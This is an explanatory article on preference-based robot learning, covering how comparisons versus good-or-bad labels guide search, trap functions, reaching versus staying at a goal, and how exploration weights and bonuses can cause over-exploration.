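The total is 0.85. Showing C again would score 0.80, even though C and D both have an average utility of 0.80. The extra 0.05 comes from choosing between them after hearing her answer. A run that spends 0.3 of its time halfway and 0.7 close to the lights also scores 0.85. It is certain to beat C, so the robot would learn nothing from the comparison. Information therefore raises the score only to the extent that it leads to a better run.

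With hundreds of features, computing these averages exactly is impractical. Akrour and colleagues instead solve the optimisation problem twice, once with the added constraint that the new run is better and once with the constraint that it is worse, and use the two solutions in place of the averages. They estimate how likely each answer is from the inverse of the minimised quantity, because that quantity is large when the answer is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The approximation is not guaranteed to be close to the best choice. In artificial tests with 10 to 100 features, it closely tracked an estimate that needs more computation, but became less accurate as the number of features grew.

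A robot that generalises from comparisons can need far fewer of them. In the 2011 paper, Akrour and colleagues simulated a robot that had to cross a maze. A program acted as the evaluator and preferred runs that came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. Over 41 experiments, the robot needed an average of 39 demonstrations to reach the goal when it learned a utility from these preferences, and 140 when the preferences guided an evolutionary search directly. On a task where two robots had to explore an arena together, learning was about ten times faster with the learned utility.

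The advantage over direct search depended on the choice of features. When the maze robot learned a utility over the 121 weights of its neural network instead of over its behaviour, it did no better than the direct search. Networks with similar weights can behave very differently, so they may not deserve similar ranks.

### The RiverSwim analysis

Akrour and colleagues also proved that their 2011 method makes progress on RiverSwim, an artificial problem with N states in a row. The learner starts at the left end, and the goal is to reach the right end. Its policy assigns "left" or "right" to each state, and the evaluator prefers whichever run gets farther right. The run depends only on where the first "left" occurs, so this is LeadingOnes in another form.

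Suppose the evaluator has seen runs that reached states 2, 5 and 6, and ranked them in that order from worst to best. The learned weights are 1/3 for each of states 3, 4 and 5, 1 for state 6, and 0 for the rest. A run that reached state 4 would therefore have a utility of 2/3, although the evaluator never saw such a run. The three ranks give the learner a utility that increases with each state from 2 to 6.

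The learner creates new policies by flipping each state's action with probability 1/N. To get one state farther, it has to flip the first "left" and leave the earlier actions alone, which happens with probability at least 1/(e·N), or about one try in 27 with ten states. If the exploration weight is small enough, the selection rule ranks such a policy above all those that get less far. The learned utility alone would tie it with the best run so far, because state 7 has a weight of 0 until a run has reached it, so the novelty bonus breaks the tie.

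The proof assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes and that every step to the right improves the run. It shows that the learner keeps advancing, but not how many comparisons a harder task would need. In a simulated version on a 4-by-4 grid, where 16 steps allowed 6,334 distinguishable behaviours, the method found an optimal policy after about 30 calls to the evaluator. A method that looked only for novelty needed about 20, so a grid this small gives little evidence about the value of preferences.

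### APRIL's two tests

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two standard simulated problems. In one, the mountain-car problem, a car in a valley must reach the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive it straight up, so it must rock back and forth to build up speed. A program acted as the evaluator and preferred the run that reached the top sooner or, if neither did, the one that came closer to the top at any point in 1,000 time steps.

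In the cancer-treatment problem, the learner chose a drug dose every month for a year. A higher dose shrank the simulated tumour but increased toxicity. The program rated the treatment with the lower final sum of tumour size and toxicity as better. The researchers added random noise to the patient's response at four levels, including zero.

The experiments compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which received an expert's demonstration at the start, and averaged the results over 101 runs. Inverse reinforcement learning found an optimal policy after about seven rounds on the mountain car problem and in the second round on the cancer problem. APRIL caught up on both problems after 15 rounds, with one comparison per round. CMA-ES, a general-purpose evolutionary optimiser, did not catch up on either problem in the rounds tested.

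These results show that a couple of dozen comparisons can be enough when the evaluator can rank failures informatively. The programs had a very good way to do this. "Closer to the top" ranks almost any two failed climbs, and the program applied it consistently, which a person might not. The tasks were also small, with two numbers describing the car or the patient and one for each action. *DAPPER* warned in 2025 that comparisons can still make robot learning impractically slow, so 15 may not be typical.

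The mountain car also shows an advantage of comparing whole runs. The car has to drive away from the goal before it can reach it, so rewarding it at every moment for getting closer would discourage that necessary first move. The evaluator judges only how close the car got in the end, so she doesn't penalise it for driving away first.

### When "better" leads the wrong way

A search by small changes succeeds only if every unacceptable behaviour has a better one within the learner's reach. A function is unimodal if every candidate that is not optimal can be improved by flipping a single bit. Wegener proves that the (1+1) algorithm needs at most e·n·(L − 1) tries on average for such a function, where L is the number of quality levels. For n = 10 turns and the eleven levels of OneMax or LeadingOnes, the bound is 272 tries.

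The bound is useful only if there are few levels, because the path of improvements may be very long. Suppose a route passes through three junctions, with L for a left turn and R for a right turn. The evaluator ranks the routes LLL, RLL, RRL, RRR and LRR from worst to best, puts the other three below all of these, and accepts only LRR. A learner that starts at LLL and changes one turn at a time has to follow the whole sequence, because every other change makes the route worse. It makes four changes, although LRR differs from LLL in only two turns.

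On longer strings, such detours can grow exponentially. *On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm* (Droste, Jansen and Wegener, 1998) proves that the algorithm needs exponential time on one unimodal function. The 2001 report by Droste and colleagues shows that every search method needs exponential time on at least one unimodal function. An evaluator can therefore answer truthfully, always pointing to a real improvement, and still lead the learner along a route too long to finish.

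A worse case arises when the improvements lead away from the target. Suppose a dock stands behind a wall to the robot's right, and the only way in is to turn left at all three junctions. The evaluator accepts only LLL. Of two failed runs, she prefers the one that ends at the shorter straight-line distance from the dock, and each right turn brings the robot closer to the wall and so to the dock. The robot starts with LLR, which has only one wrong turn.

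1. It changes the first turn and tries RLR. This is better, so it keeps the change.
2. It changes the second turn and tries RRR. This is better, so it keeps the change.
3. It changes the third turn and tries RRL. This is worse, so it goes back to RRR.

Now every turn is wrong, and the evaluator would judge the route worse after any single correction. Six of the eight possible starting routes end this way. The other two are LLL, which is the target, and RLL, where the first change happens to produce it. If the robot had ignored her preferences and tried the routes in random order, it would have found the dock in 4.5 tries on average and eight at most. With ten junctions, only two of the 1,024 starting routes would succeed.

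Search theorists call this kind of function a trap. The (1+1) algorithm can escape only by flipping all n bits at once, which has a probability of 1 in nⁿ. Droste and colleagues report that the algorithm takes about nⁿ tries on average, which is also the longest average time possible for it on any function. For ten turns, that is 10 billion tries. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014) contrasts this with complete search, which needs at most 2ⁿ tries for any function, or 1,024 here. A misleading grading can therefore make the search far slower than checking every possibility with no grading.

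A learner that knows how the grading misleads can still use it. In the trap, the target is the exact opposite of the route that the comparisons favour. Droste and colleagues describe a remedy that Darrell Whitley proposed in 1997: test the opposite of every candidate as well. This at most doubles the number of tries compared with OneMax, but it works only because the target is opposite the favoured route. If the target could be anywhere while the comparisons still led to RRR, the learner would gain nothing from them. Droste and colleagues show that the best possible average number of tries is then 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.5, the same as for a needle.

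## Reaching a goal and staying in it

Once comparisons have brought the docking robot to its target, it may still turn away a moment later. In any run, the robot may never reach the state next to the target, reach it and leave, or reach it and stay. A good-or-bad label has only two values, so at least two of these three outcomes must get the same label. Akrour and colleagues took it as known that an evaluator has to distinguish bad behaviour from very bad. After the docking experiment and a test in a simulated grid, where the learner seemed to explore too much, they suggested that the evaluator also has to distinguish good behaviour from very good, such as merely visiting the target from staying there.

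If the evaluator accepts only runs in which the robot reaches the target and stays there, she gives the same "bad" label to a run that reaches the target and then leaves as to one in which the robot spins on the spot. The labels then again give the robot no guidance until it happens to produce a run that stays. If she instead accepts every run that reaches the target, the search is easier, but the labels can't teach the robot to stay. Even if it happens to stay, that run gets the same "good" label as one in which it leaves, so the robot has no reason to prefer staying.

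### Where researchers set the bar

Robot researchers differ on how long a trained robot must stay at the goal to pass a test. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts a run as successful if it meets the goal at any time step, even if the robot lifts an object only briefly, and notes that earlier work on robot manipulation does the same. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) requires its robot to catch a tumbling object, bring it nearly to rest, and maintain both the grip and the low speed throughout the final second. The trained policy did this in 995 of 1,000 test episodes. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a robot arm has four seconds for each of three targets and must stay within 10 cm of each one for the last second.

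The choice can change the results a great deal. In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) studied a simulated robot that had to put two mugs on two plates. The benchmark stops a run as soon as both mugs are in place, and it counted 47 successes. They reran all 47 and let the robot continue for one more second. The mugs stayed in place throughout that second in only 16 runs. In one run, a mug touched its plate while the gripper was still holding it, and the robot then lifted it off again.

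They write both standards in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what a measured quantity must do over time. At each time step, a margin shows how far the robot is inside or outside the permitted limit. The operator "once" takes the largest margin in a period, and "historically" takes the smallest. A positive result means that the run meets the standard. If the docking robot had to be within 10 cm of its target, three runs might give these results over four steps:

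| Run | Distance from target (cm) | Once | Historically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops short | 12, 12, 12, 12 | −2 | −2 |
| Visits and leaves | 4, 12, 15, 20 | +6 | −10 |
| Stays | 9, 8, 8, 9 | +2 | +1 |

An evaluator who wants the robot to dock can rank the runs in the order she wants by counting how many of the two standards each run meets. Stopping short meets none, the visit meets one, and the stay meets both. Neither column gives this order on its own. "Once" ranks the visit above the stay because the visiting robot came closer, and "Historically" ranks stopping short above the visit because the visiting robot ended up farther away.

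A strict standard for success becomes a problem when it is all the learner has to learn from, but it is harmless when researchers use it only for testing, as in *LLMs as MDP Designers*.

### What one extra grade is worth

Suppose that 1 policy in 100 reaches the target, and that 1 in 100 variants of such a policy also stays there. A random policy then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the target and staying. If the evaluator labels only staying as good, the robot needs about 10,000 tries on average to find a good policy, and the evaluator's first label conveys about 0.0015 bits.

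Now suppose she calls a run "good" if it reaches the target and "very good" if it stays there. The robot can then search in two steps.

1. It tries random policies until she calls one "good". This takes 100 tries on average.
2. It keeps that policy and tries variants of it until she calls one "very good". This takes about another 100.

The total is about 200 tries instead of 10,000, because the numbers of tries in the two searches are now added instead of multiplied. Her first answer gives about 0.08 bits of information, over 50 times as much as before.

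The gain depends on how evenly the extra grade divides the difficulty. If 1 policy in 1,000 reached the target and 1 in 10 variants stayed, the search would still take 10,000 tries with a label only on staying, but about 1,010 with both grades. More grades can help further, since four steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of success, would take 40 tries.

All of this assumes that the robot can vary a policy without losing what already works. Let q be the share of variants that still reach the target, and suppose that 1 in 100 of those stays. The first policy to reach the target also has a 1 in 100 chance of staying, so the average number of tries is

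100 + 0.99 × 100/q.

If every variant still reaches the target, the search takes 199 tries on average. If half of them do, it takes 298, and if a tenth do, 1,090. If only 1 variant in 100 still reaches it, the average is 10,000. At that rate, variants are no better than new random policies, so the extra grade doesn't reduce the number of tries.

The docking robot's policy table meets this assumption well. The row for the state next to the target has no effect until the robot gets there, so changing it doesn't disturb the approach. Suppose there is no noise, the approach passes through five states, and only one of the five actions is right in each. A random table then reaches the target with a probability of 1 in 5⁵, or 1 in 3,125. To stay, it also needs "stand still" in the row for the target, which lowers the probability to 1 in 15,625. With the extra grade, the robot needs 3,125 tries on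 average to arrive and at most four more to find the action that keeps it there. The grade cuts the total about fivefold, but 3,125 tries are still far too many for a human evaluator, and only comparisons between runs that never arrive can reduce that number.

Other kinds of policy are harder to vary safely. A neural network, for instance, may use the same weights to reach the target and to stay there, so a change that helps it stay could prevent it from arriving.

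Staying at a goal can also require the robot to move differently throughout the episode. In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) used a three-armed robot that had to lift a cube to a given position and orientation. Vibrations could make the cube slip, and dropping it often erased all progress in that episode, so the researchers also trained a policy whose actions were smoothed over time.

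### How time in each state records the difference

The docking robot does not need separate grades for reaching and staying if the evaluator compares whole runs. It describes each run by the time spent in each of its 16 states, discounted by 0.95 per step as in its utility estimate. The value for state j is

Φ(j) = the sum of 0.95ʰ over all steps h at which the robot is in state j,

where h runs from 0 to 79. Take two runs that both reach the target:

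- Run E arrives at step 10 and leaves after one step. Its value for the target state is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60.
- Run F arrives at step 20 and stays. Its value is 0.95²⁰ + 0.95²¹ + … + 0.95⁷⁹ = (0.95²⁰ − 0.95⁸⁰)/0.05 = 6.84.

Although F reaches the target later than E, its discounted time there is more than eleven times as large. Akrour and colleagues then normalise each run's values to add up to 1 over the 16 states. The values for every 80-step run originally add up to 19.67, so dividing by that total gives target values of 0.03 for E and 0.35 for F and leaves their ratio unchanged.

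To see what the robot can learn from comparing E and F, treat the other 15 states as a single state called "elsewhere". Before normalisation, E has a value of 19.07 for elsewhere and F has 12.83. If the evaluator prefers F, the weights w must satisfy

6.84·w(target) + 12.83·w(elsewhere) > 0.60·w(target) + 19.07·w(elsewhere).

This simplifies to w(target) > w(elsewhere), so the robot learns from one comparison that time at the target is worth more than time elsewhere. It treats the weights as rewards and uses a model of how its actions change its state to plan the policy that collects the most reward. Following that policy, the robot goes to the target and stays there.

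A robot that plans this way could learn to stay at the target without ever seeing a run that stays there. If the evaluator prefers a brief visit to a run that never arrives, the target's weight also rises, and the robot will plan to spend more time there. But if she cares only about arrival, her next answer can undo this, because she would judge E and F equal, and their utilities can be equal only if w(target) = w(elsewhere).

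### Early experiments

In the e-puck docking experiment, the researchers acted as the human evaluators. They ran the learning process five times and recorded how much the robot visited the target state. After five judgements, all five learned policies reached the target. Average performance fell at the sixth judgement because, in one run, the evaluator had preferred a behaviour that spent significantly less time at the target. Judging only whether the robot arrived would have ruled out this mistake, but it could not have taught the robot to stay.

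The learned weights also show how the robot moved from one level of quality to the next. Some states between the start and the target gained weight after the first judgements and lost it later. Reaching them was valuable when the robot otherwise made no progress, but less so once it could reach the target.

Akrour and colleagues call the docking task easy because the robot could travel from the start to the target without ever losing sight of the lights. The robot also had a ready-made model of how its actions changed its state, so it needed the five judgements only to learn what the expert wanted, not how to move.

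*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar experiment with Nao, a humanoid robot that had to reach a target posture such as a raised hand. The researchers trained the physical robot, apparently with a human evaluator, since they describe simulated feedback only for their other tasks. The robot had three actions and estimated their effects from 1,000 randomly chosen examples. Each demonstration lasted ten steps. Over five runs, the robot needed an average of 10 judgements to reach the target with 13 states and 24 with 20 states.

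In the 20-state version, the shortest route to the target took ten actions. A demonstration was also ten actions long, so even a perfect run ended on arrival. The 24 judgements therefore measure only how quickly the robot learned to reach a posture, not whether it could hold it. With 13 states, the shortest route took five actions, which left some time at the target. If only one ten-action route led to the target in the larger version, a random policy would have found it with a probability of 1 in 3¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. So the evaluator must have given useful information about runs that did not reach the target.

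The same paper includes two simulated tasks in which success means staying balanced. In one, cart-pole, the learner moves a cart to keep a pole upright. A program judged the demonstrations, preferring the longest but making some random errors. The learner needed only two judgements on average over 48 runs. One reason is that comparisons distinguish many levels of failure, so a pole that stays up for 200 steps beats one that falls after 100. The learner also had 33,000 recorded examples of how the cart and pole moved, and it described each demonstration by only nine features. The feature closest to the balanced position received the highest weight.

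The bicycle task was harder. The learner controlled a bicycle through a neural network with 210 weights and had to keep it upright for up to 30,000 steps. Policies tended either to fall within 300 steps or to last all 30,000, so labelling only whether the bicycle stayed up would have revealed little about the failures. The researchers measured performance by how upright the bicycle stayed on average, which also distinguishes rides of the same length. Over 21 runs with simulated feedback, the learner needed an average of 15 judgements to solve the task.

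Akrour and colleagues compare these results with those in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012). They report that Wilson's method needed about 15 judgements to keep the pole balanced for more than 1,400 steps, and about 20 for the bicycle. They attribute their advantage on the bicycle to learning a utility over behaviours, which has a fifth as many parameters as the policy Wilson and colleagues learned.

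The comparison is imperfect because the evaluators had different tasks. Wilson and colleagues used a program with access to a nearly optimal policy. For each question, it compared two short clips with the same starting state and chose the one closer to what that policy would have done. In the bicycle task, each clip lasted 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, so a person answering 20 such questions would watch 12,000 steps. The 2014 method used only 15 questions, but each new demonstration could last 30,000 steps. Including the initial demonstration, the evaluator might have to watch up to 480,000 steps, so this method could take much more of her time despite requiring fewer judgements.

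Short clips can teach balance because they can start near it. Wilson and colleagues began their bicycle clips close to a balanced position, since from most other positions the bicycle goes into a spiral that no policy can correct. They skipped the first step of the two-step search above and searched only for policies that keep the bicycle balanced. This makes each judgement more useful, but somebody has to know which starting states are promising, and the learner isn't taught how to reach them. In the 2014 experiments, the learner could not choose its starting states in this way.

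### Early arrival or a long stay

An evaluator may care more about how soon the robot arrives than about how long it stays. In the simulated 25-state grid, Akrour and colleagues used a program that chose whichever run reached the target first or, if neither did, the one that came nearest. This rule ranks run E, which arrives at step 10, above run F, which arrives at step 20, even though E spends much less time at the target. Fitting weights to this answer gives w(target) < w(elsewhere), the opposite of what the evaluator intended.

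Akrour and colleagues suspected that this rule had caused some of the trouble in their test and suggested preferring runs that stay longer at the target. *Interactive Robot Education* describes a test on a grid of the same size with a different simulated evaluator. This evaluator gave every state a hidden value, with 1 for the target, 1/2 for the states beside it and smaller values farther away. It compared runs by their total value, again with some errors. A robot could then score higher by approaching the target, by reaching it sooner and by staying there.

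Preferring long stays usually rewards early arrival as well. A run that arrives at step 10 and stays has a target value of 11.64, compared with 6.84 for one that arrives at step 20 and stays. The two aims conflict only when the robot leaves the goal in the run where it arrived earlier.

Discounting can make that conflict worse. Suppose run G arrives at step 10, stays for 17 steps and then wanders off. Its discounted target value is 6.97, slightly more than the 6.84 for F, which stays for the last 60 steps. An evaluator who wants the robot to be docked at the end would prefer F. With only two weights, for "target" and "elsewhere", the robot could fit that choice only by weighting the target lower than elsewhere, so even a sincere preference for staying can mislead it. The method also allows runs to be compared without discounting. F would then have 60 steps at the target and G only 17, so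 the same answer would raise the target's weight. Adding a feature for the robot's final state would also capture the evaluator's preference.

### Tasks that end on arrival

Some tasks require reaching a goal but not staying in it. In the mountain car task, the car only has to reach the top of a hill, and Wilson and colleagues penalise it for every step it takes. An evaluator needs to judge only whether the car arrives and how soon.

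A learner that values time in each state can learn the wrong behaviour if the run stops when it reaches the target. Suppose the target has a weight of 1, the state beside it has 0.5, and all other states have 0. A robot that reaches the target at step 20 collects 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 before the run stops. If it instead waits beside the target from step 20 until step 79, it collects 0.5 × 6.84 = 3.42, so it will learn to wait there even though the target correctly has the highest weight.

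One remedy is to count all the remaining steps as time at the target, which raises the value of arriving at step 20 to 6.84. Another is to give a penalty for every step before arrival, as in the mountain-car task. With a penalty of 1 per step and the same discount, the total penalty is 12.83 for arriving at step 20 and 19.67 for never arriving.

A run can also stop when the goal is reached, even if the task requires the result to last. The mug benchmark stops the simulation when the mugs are in place, but a person who wants a mug on a plate presumably wants it to stay there. Balancing tasks instead stop on failure, when the pole or the bicycle falls, so a longer run is always better. Treating longer runs as better would be wrong for the mountain car, because its longest run is the one in which it never reaches the top.

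## How finer preferences can cause too much exploration

Over-exploration means continuing to try new behaviours when refining or repeating a known good one would work better. Once the docking robot can reach its target and stay there, most other behaviours are worse than one it already has. But an evaluator who can still tell good runs from slightly better ones may keep the robot searching.

Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how often the robot will use what it learns. Suppose the best known run has a value of 0.8. A very different run has an average value of 0.5, but a 1 in 10 chance of beating the known run by 0.05. Trying it lowers the value of that attempt by 0.3 on average and adds an average of 0.005 to each later use, so 60 later uses make up for the loss. The trial is useful exploration if the robot will dock another 1,000 times, but over-exploration if it will dock only another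 20 times.

Endless refinement wastes trials in a different way from over-exploration. The robot tries small variations on the good run, each worth 0.79 on average with a 1 in 10 chance of gaining 0.001. It keeps performing well, but the evaluator has to watch every variation for almost no improvement. When a robot over-explores, she also has to watch many poor runs.

### How success raises the exploration weight

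The 2011 method of Akrour and colleagues chooses the next policy by the score

F = J + α·E,

where J is the run's estimated utility, E is its novelty compared with the most similar run shown so far, and α is the exploration weight. As on RiverSwim, only the novelty term gives the robot a reason to look for states it has never visited.

The exploration weight changes after every judgement. If the new run is better, the learner multiplies α by a number c greater than 1. Otherwise it divides α by the p-th root of c, so that p failures cancel out one success. If a fraction s of the runs succeed, then n rounds multiply the weight by

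c^(n·(s − (1 − s)/p)).

This is greater than 1 when s > (1 − s)/p, which simplifies to s > 1/(p + 1). The weight grows above that success rate and shrinks below it.

Akrour and colleagues give no values of c and p for the exploration weight. They use a similar rule to control how much new policies vary, with a factor of 1.5 after an improvement and 1.5^(−1/4) otherwise. The same factors here would mean c = 1.5 and p = 4, and a threshold of 20%. Ten rounds would then change the weight as follows:

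| "Better" answers in ten rounds | Weight multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 58 |

Suppose the robot produces ten good runs in a row, each slightly better than the last. An evaluator who can only label runs "good" or "bad" reports no improvement, and the weight falls to about a third. An evaluator who compares each run with the last answers "better" ten times, and the weight rises 58-fold. Bringing it back down would then take 40 failures, which could use up most of the evaluator's patience.

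Finer judgements help at first. If the evaluator has called every run "bad" so far, all the utility weights are 0 and novelty alone decides what the robot shows next, however small α is. Her first comparisons give the search a direction, so it depends less on novelty. Finer judgements begin to cause too much exploration when she keeps reporting improvements among runs that are already good.

The rule may correct itself. Akrour and colleagues took inspiration from evolutionary search, where a high success rate is a sign that the random changes are too small. Larger changes succeed less often, which stops them from growing further. Similarly, a large exploration weight should select strange runs that rarely improve on the best one, and those failures would reduce the weight.

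However, that depends on what counts as a success, and the 2011 paper gives two definitions. In its text, a run must improve on all earlier runs, while in its formula it only has to beat the previous one. Suppose the quality of each run is random, so the robot makes no progress. The chance that run t is the best so far is 1/t, which is below 20% from the sixth run onwards, so the weight falls under the first definition. But each run beats the previous one half the time, so under the second definition the weight grows about 4.6-fold every ten rounds.

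Under the second definition, whether the weight rises or falls can depend on how fine the judgements are. If nine runs in ten are good and the evaluator only labels them good or bad, a run beats its predecessor only when a good run follows a bad one. This happens 9% of the time, and the weight shrinks. If she can tell any two runs apart, a run beats its predecessor 50% of the time, and the weight grows.

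All of this follows from the update rule. Akrour and colleagues do not discuss good-or-bad labels in that paper or say that finer preferences cause over-exploration. When their later learner seemed to explore too much in the 25-state grid, they even asked for finer judgements, but that learner had no exploration weight that a string of successes could raise.

### Why staying at a goal is not novel

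The 2011 method measures the novelty of a run by the states it visits. If a states appear only in the new run, b only in an earlier run and c in both, the difference between the two runs is

Δ = (a + b − c) / √((a + c)·(b + c)).

This c is unrelated to the factor in the update rule. The difference is −1, the lowest possible, for two runs that visit exactly the same states (a = b = 0), and 2 for two runs of equal size with no states in common.

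The formula ignores how long the robot spends in each state. Suppose its best run passes through five states, reaches the target and stays there, so it visits six states. A new run that takes the same path but arrives sooner and stays longer visits the same six states, so its novelty is −1. Another run takes the same path to the target but then leaves for three new states. With a = 3, b = 0 and c = 6, its novelty is −3/√54, or −0.41, if the best run is the most similar one so far.

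The run that leaves is therefore 0.59 more novel. At an exploration weight of 0.1, this adds 0.06 to its score. After ten successes, the weight is 5.8 and the same difference adds 3.4. Since the learner tries to place neighbouring runs in the evaluator's ranking at least 1 apart, the addition could make up for a lead of about three ranks. Estimated utility accounts for time at the target, but a large enough exploration weight can override it.

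### The maze and two-robot experiments

Akrour and colleagues compared their preference-based method with one that ignored the evaluator and always showed the most novel policy. In the 4-by-4 grid, where the robot had to reach a corner and stay there, the novelty search was the first to find an optimal policy. But it found only two optimal policies in the first 100 demonstrations, while the preference-based method found about 25. After showing its first optimal policy, the preference-based robot apparently still showed worse ones about two-thirds of the time. Akrour and colleagues don't describe this as over-exploration.

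Novelty search did much worse in the maze, worse even than the search guided directly by the evaluator's preferences. The simulated robot had eight infrared sensors with a range of 6 cm, so all places far from a wall looked alike to it. It had 2,000 time steps to reach a goal about 1,000 moves away. The researchers suggest that novelty search may not work well with larger sets of possible policies.

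The method that learned a utility was faster than the direct search because it filtered out unpromising policies before the evaluator saw them. To do this, the robot ran 70 policies by itself between demonstrations, or about 2,600 runs for its 39 demonstrations. Exploring too much at this stage wastes the robot's time even when the evaluator never sees the extra runs.

In the other experiment, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena together. A program counted the floor tiles that either robot visited while the two were close together, and preferred runs with higher counts. Most policies made the robots wander, so they were rarely close. Novelty search did slightly worse than the direct search here too, even though the task was to explore. Seeking unfamiliar combinations of sensor and motor readings does not necessarily lead two robots to cover new ground side by side.

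The maze program also ignored small differences, treating two runs as tied if they differed by less than 50 units of distance or 50 time steps. Under the formula, a tie lowers the exploration weight, so this tolerance would have limited how far a series of tiny improvements could raise it. The experiments did not vary the tolerance, so they did not directly test whether finer preferences cause too much exploration.

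### Learners that seek uncertainty

Finer judgements can also prolong exploration if the learner looks for behaviours it is unsure about. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained three neural networks to predict rewards from the same comparisons. The networks started from different random values, so they tended to disagree where comparisons were scarce. The learner received the average of their predictions plus a bonus for disagreement:

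total reward = mean + β·(standard deviation).

Suppose the three networks rate one move at 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.245. With β = 0.05, the initial value in the experiments, adding β times the standard deviation to the mean gives 0.712. The learner would choose this move over one that all three networks rate at 0.71. Good behaviours may differ by so little that even this small bonus determines which one the learner chooses.

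More levels of quality also give the networks more to disagree about. If the evaluator only labels runs good or bad, and the networks agree that ten runs are good, they have no disagreement left about those runs. If she ranks the ten runs, there are about 3.6 million possible orders, and the learner needs at least 22 comparisons to find the right one. It may need many more if she makes mistakes when comparing runs of similar quality. Until it finds that order, it can keep receiving a bonus for showing runs whose order hardly matters.

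That is inferred from how the bonus works. Liang and colleagues did not vary the number of quality levels, and their results show a benefit from exploration. They tested seven simulated robot-arm tasks, each with two limits on the number of comparisons. The bonus raised the average success rate in 12 of the 14 cases and left it at 100% in the other two. For example, it raised the rate for closing a door with 500 comparisons from 80% to 100%. However, results varied considerably between the five runs of each test, and the comparisons came from a program that made no errors.

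Later work describes more clearly how exploration bonuses can go wrong. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) explains that a learner's estimates of future reward still include old bonuses after the novelty has gone, so the learner tends to over-explore and may move back and forth between neighbouring states. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that a persistent bonus changes the reward, so the final policy may not be the best one.

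A bonus can even discourage learning. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a learner that can either inspect its world or keep a random display running. If the bonus depends on how often the learner has seen each observation, the display brings a larger bonus because it keeps producing varied labels. When the bonus covers 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises it skips the inspection. An evaluator who chooses almost at random between two nearly equal runs could have a similar effect on a learner that mistakes varied answers for information.

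### Lowering the weight over time

The simplest remedy is to shrink the bonus as training proceeds. Liang and colleagues multiply β by 1 − ρ at every training step. With ρ = 0.001, β halves about every 700 steps, and with ρ = 0.00001, about every 70,000. The evaluator can't raise β again, however often she answers "better". They also expect the disagreement to approach zero as comparisons accumulate.

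Reducing the weight β doesn't by itself remove bonuses the learner has already counted. Liang and colleagues deal with this by recalculating the stored rewards and bonuses whenever new comparisons change the networks, and applying the current β when the learner trains on the updated values.

Two studies of language models also limit the bonus. *ICPO* (2025) compared several schedules for the bonus's weight, and every schedule that reduced it over time did better than a constant weight. Raising the weight gradually and then lowering it worked well, while schedules that began with too much exploration did worse. *Count Counts* (2025) warns that giving bonuses almost everywhere encourages aimless exploration. It keeps only a fixed share of the strongest bonuses in each answer and discards isolated spikes.

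A fixed schedule cannot adjust to how hard the task is. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, report that novelty bonuses often work very well where rewards are hard to find. On easier tasks, the bonus distracts the learner, which then does worse than one trained on the task reward alone. Their method automatically raises the bonus's weight when the task requires exploration and suppresses it when it doesn't. Within a single task, a preference learner may need a high weight before the first good run, when the search is hard, and a low weight afterwards, when it is much easier. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that only rescaling or clipping a bonus makes training more stable but does not ensure that the bonus helps with the task.

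Other methods don't use a separate weight. In Thompson sampling, which Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* covers, the learner draws one set of preferences at random, in proportion to how likely each set is given the answers so far, and chooses the best option for that set. The draws vary widely at first, which produces exploration, and become more alike as evidence accumulates. With fine preferences, the draws might still differ on which of several good runs is best. The learner would then switch between nearly equal runs, with little loss of performance, instead of trying strange ones. APRIL's expected utility of selection offers similar protection, because information counts only if it could lead to a better run.

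### Stopping at "good enough"

An evaluator can also end the search herself. Good-or-bad labels are a poor guide to the search, so she compares runs until one is acceptable. She then labels that run "good", which works well as a signal for the robot to stop exploring.

Suppose 1 new run in 10 is good and 1 in 100 is very good. She will watch 10 runs on average if she stops at the first good one, and 100 if she waits for a very good one. The extra 90 runs are worthwhile only if the robot will use the better behaviour often enough.

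If she has no fixed bar, she can stop after a certain number of failures in a row, but she may then give up while improvements are still possible. If each new run has a 10% chance of being better, the next ten runs will all fail about 35% of the time, and the next 20 about 12% of the time. Finer judgements make her stop later, because any tiny improvement restarts the count. She can avoid this by restarting the count only after a minimum improvement, much like the tolerance in the maze.

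### Using judgements only to guide exploration

A more thorough remedy is to stop the evaluator's preferences from deciding what the final policy learns. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells et al., 2023) introduced Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), a method for tasks with a known goal.

1. People look at two states the robot has visited and say which is closer to the goal.
2. A neural network uses their answers to estimate how far each state is from the goal.
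3. The robot picks a visited state, favouring those with low estimates, travels there and then acts at random for a while.
4. It trains its policy by relabelling, as in the bit-flipping experiment.

The answers affect where the robot explores, but not what counts as reaching a target, so mistaken preferences can waste time without teaching the policy that the wrong place is the goal.

The robot chooses each state with probability proportional to exp(−k·f), where f is the state's estimated distance and k sets how strongly the estimates affect the choice. If two states have estimated distances of 1 and 3 and k = 1, it picks the nearer one about 7.4 times as often. With k = 0, it picks both equally often and explores in every direction. With k = 5, it almost never picks the farther one, which is risky if the estimates are wrong.

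Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks, including mazes, stacking blocks and operating kitchen cabinets, with a program providing the comparisons. HuGE solved all six. A method that trained a reward from comparisons and then maximised it ended much farther from the goal on most of the tasks. In the large maze, its average final distance from the goal was 18.5, compared with 0.8 for HuGE. A standard learner with an informed reward got even closer than HuGE in that maze.

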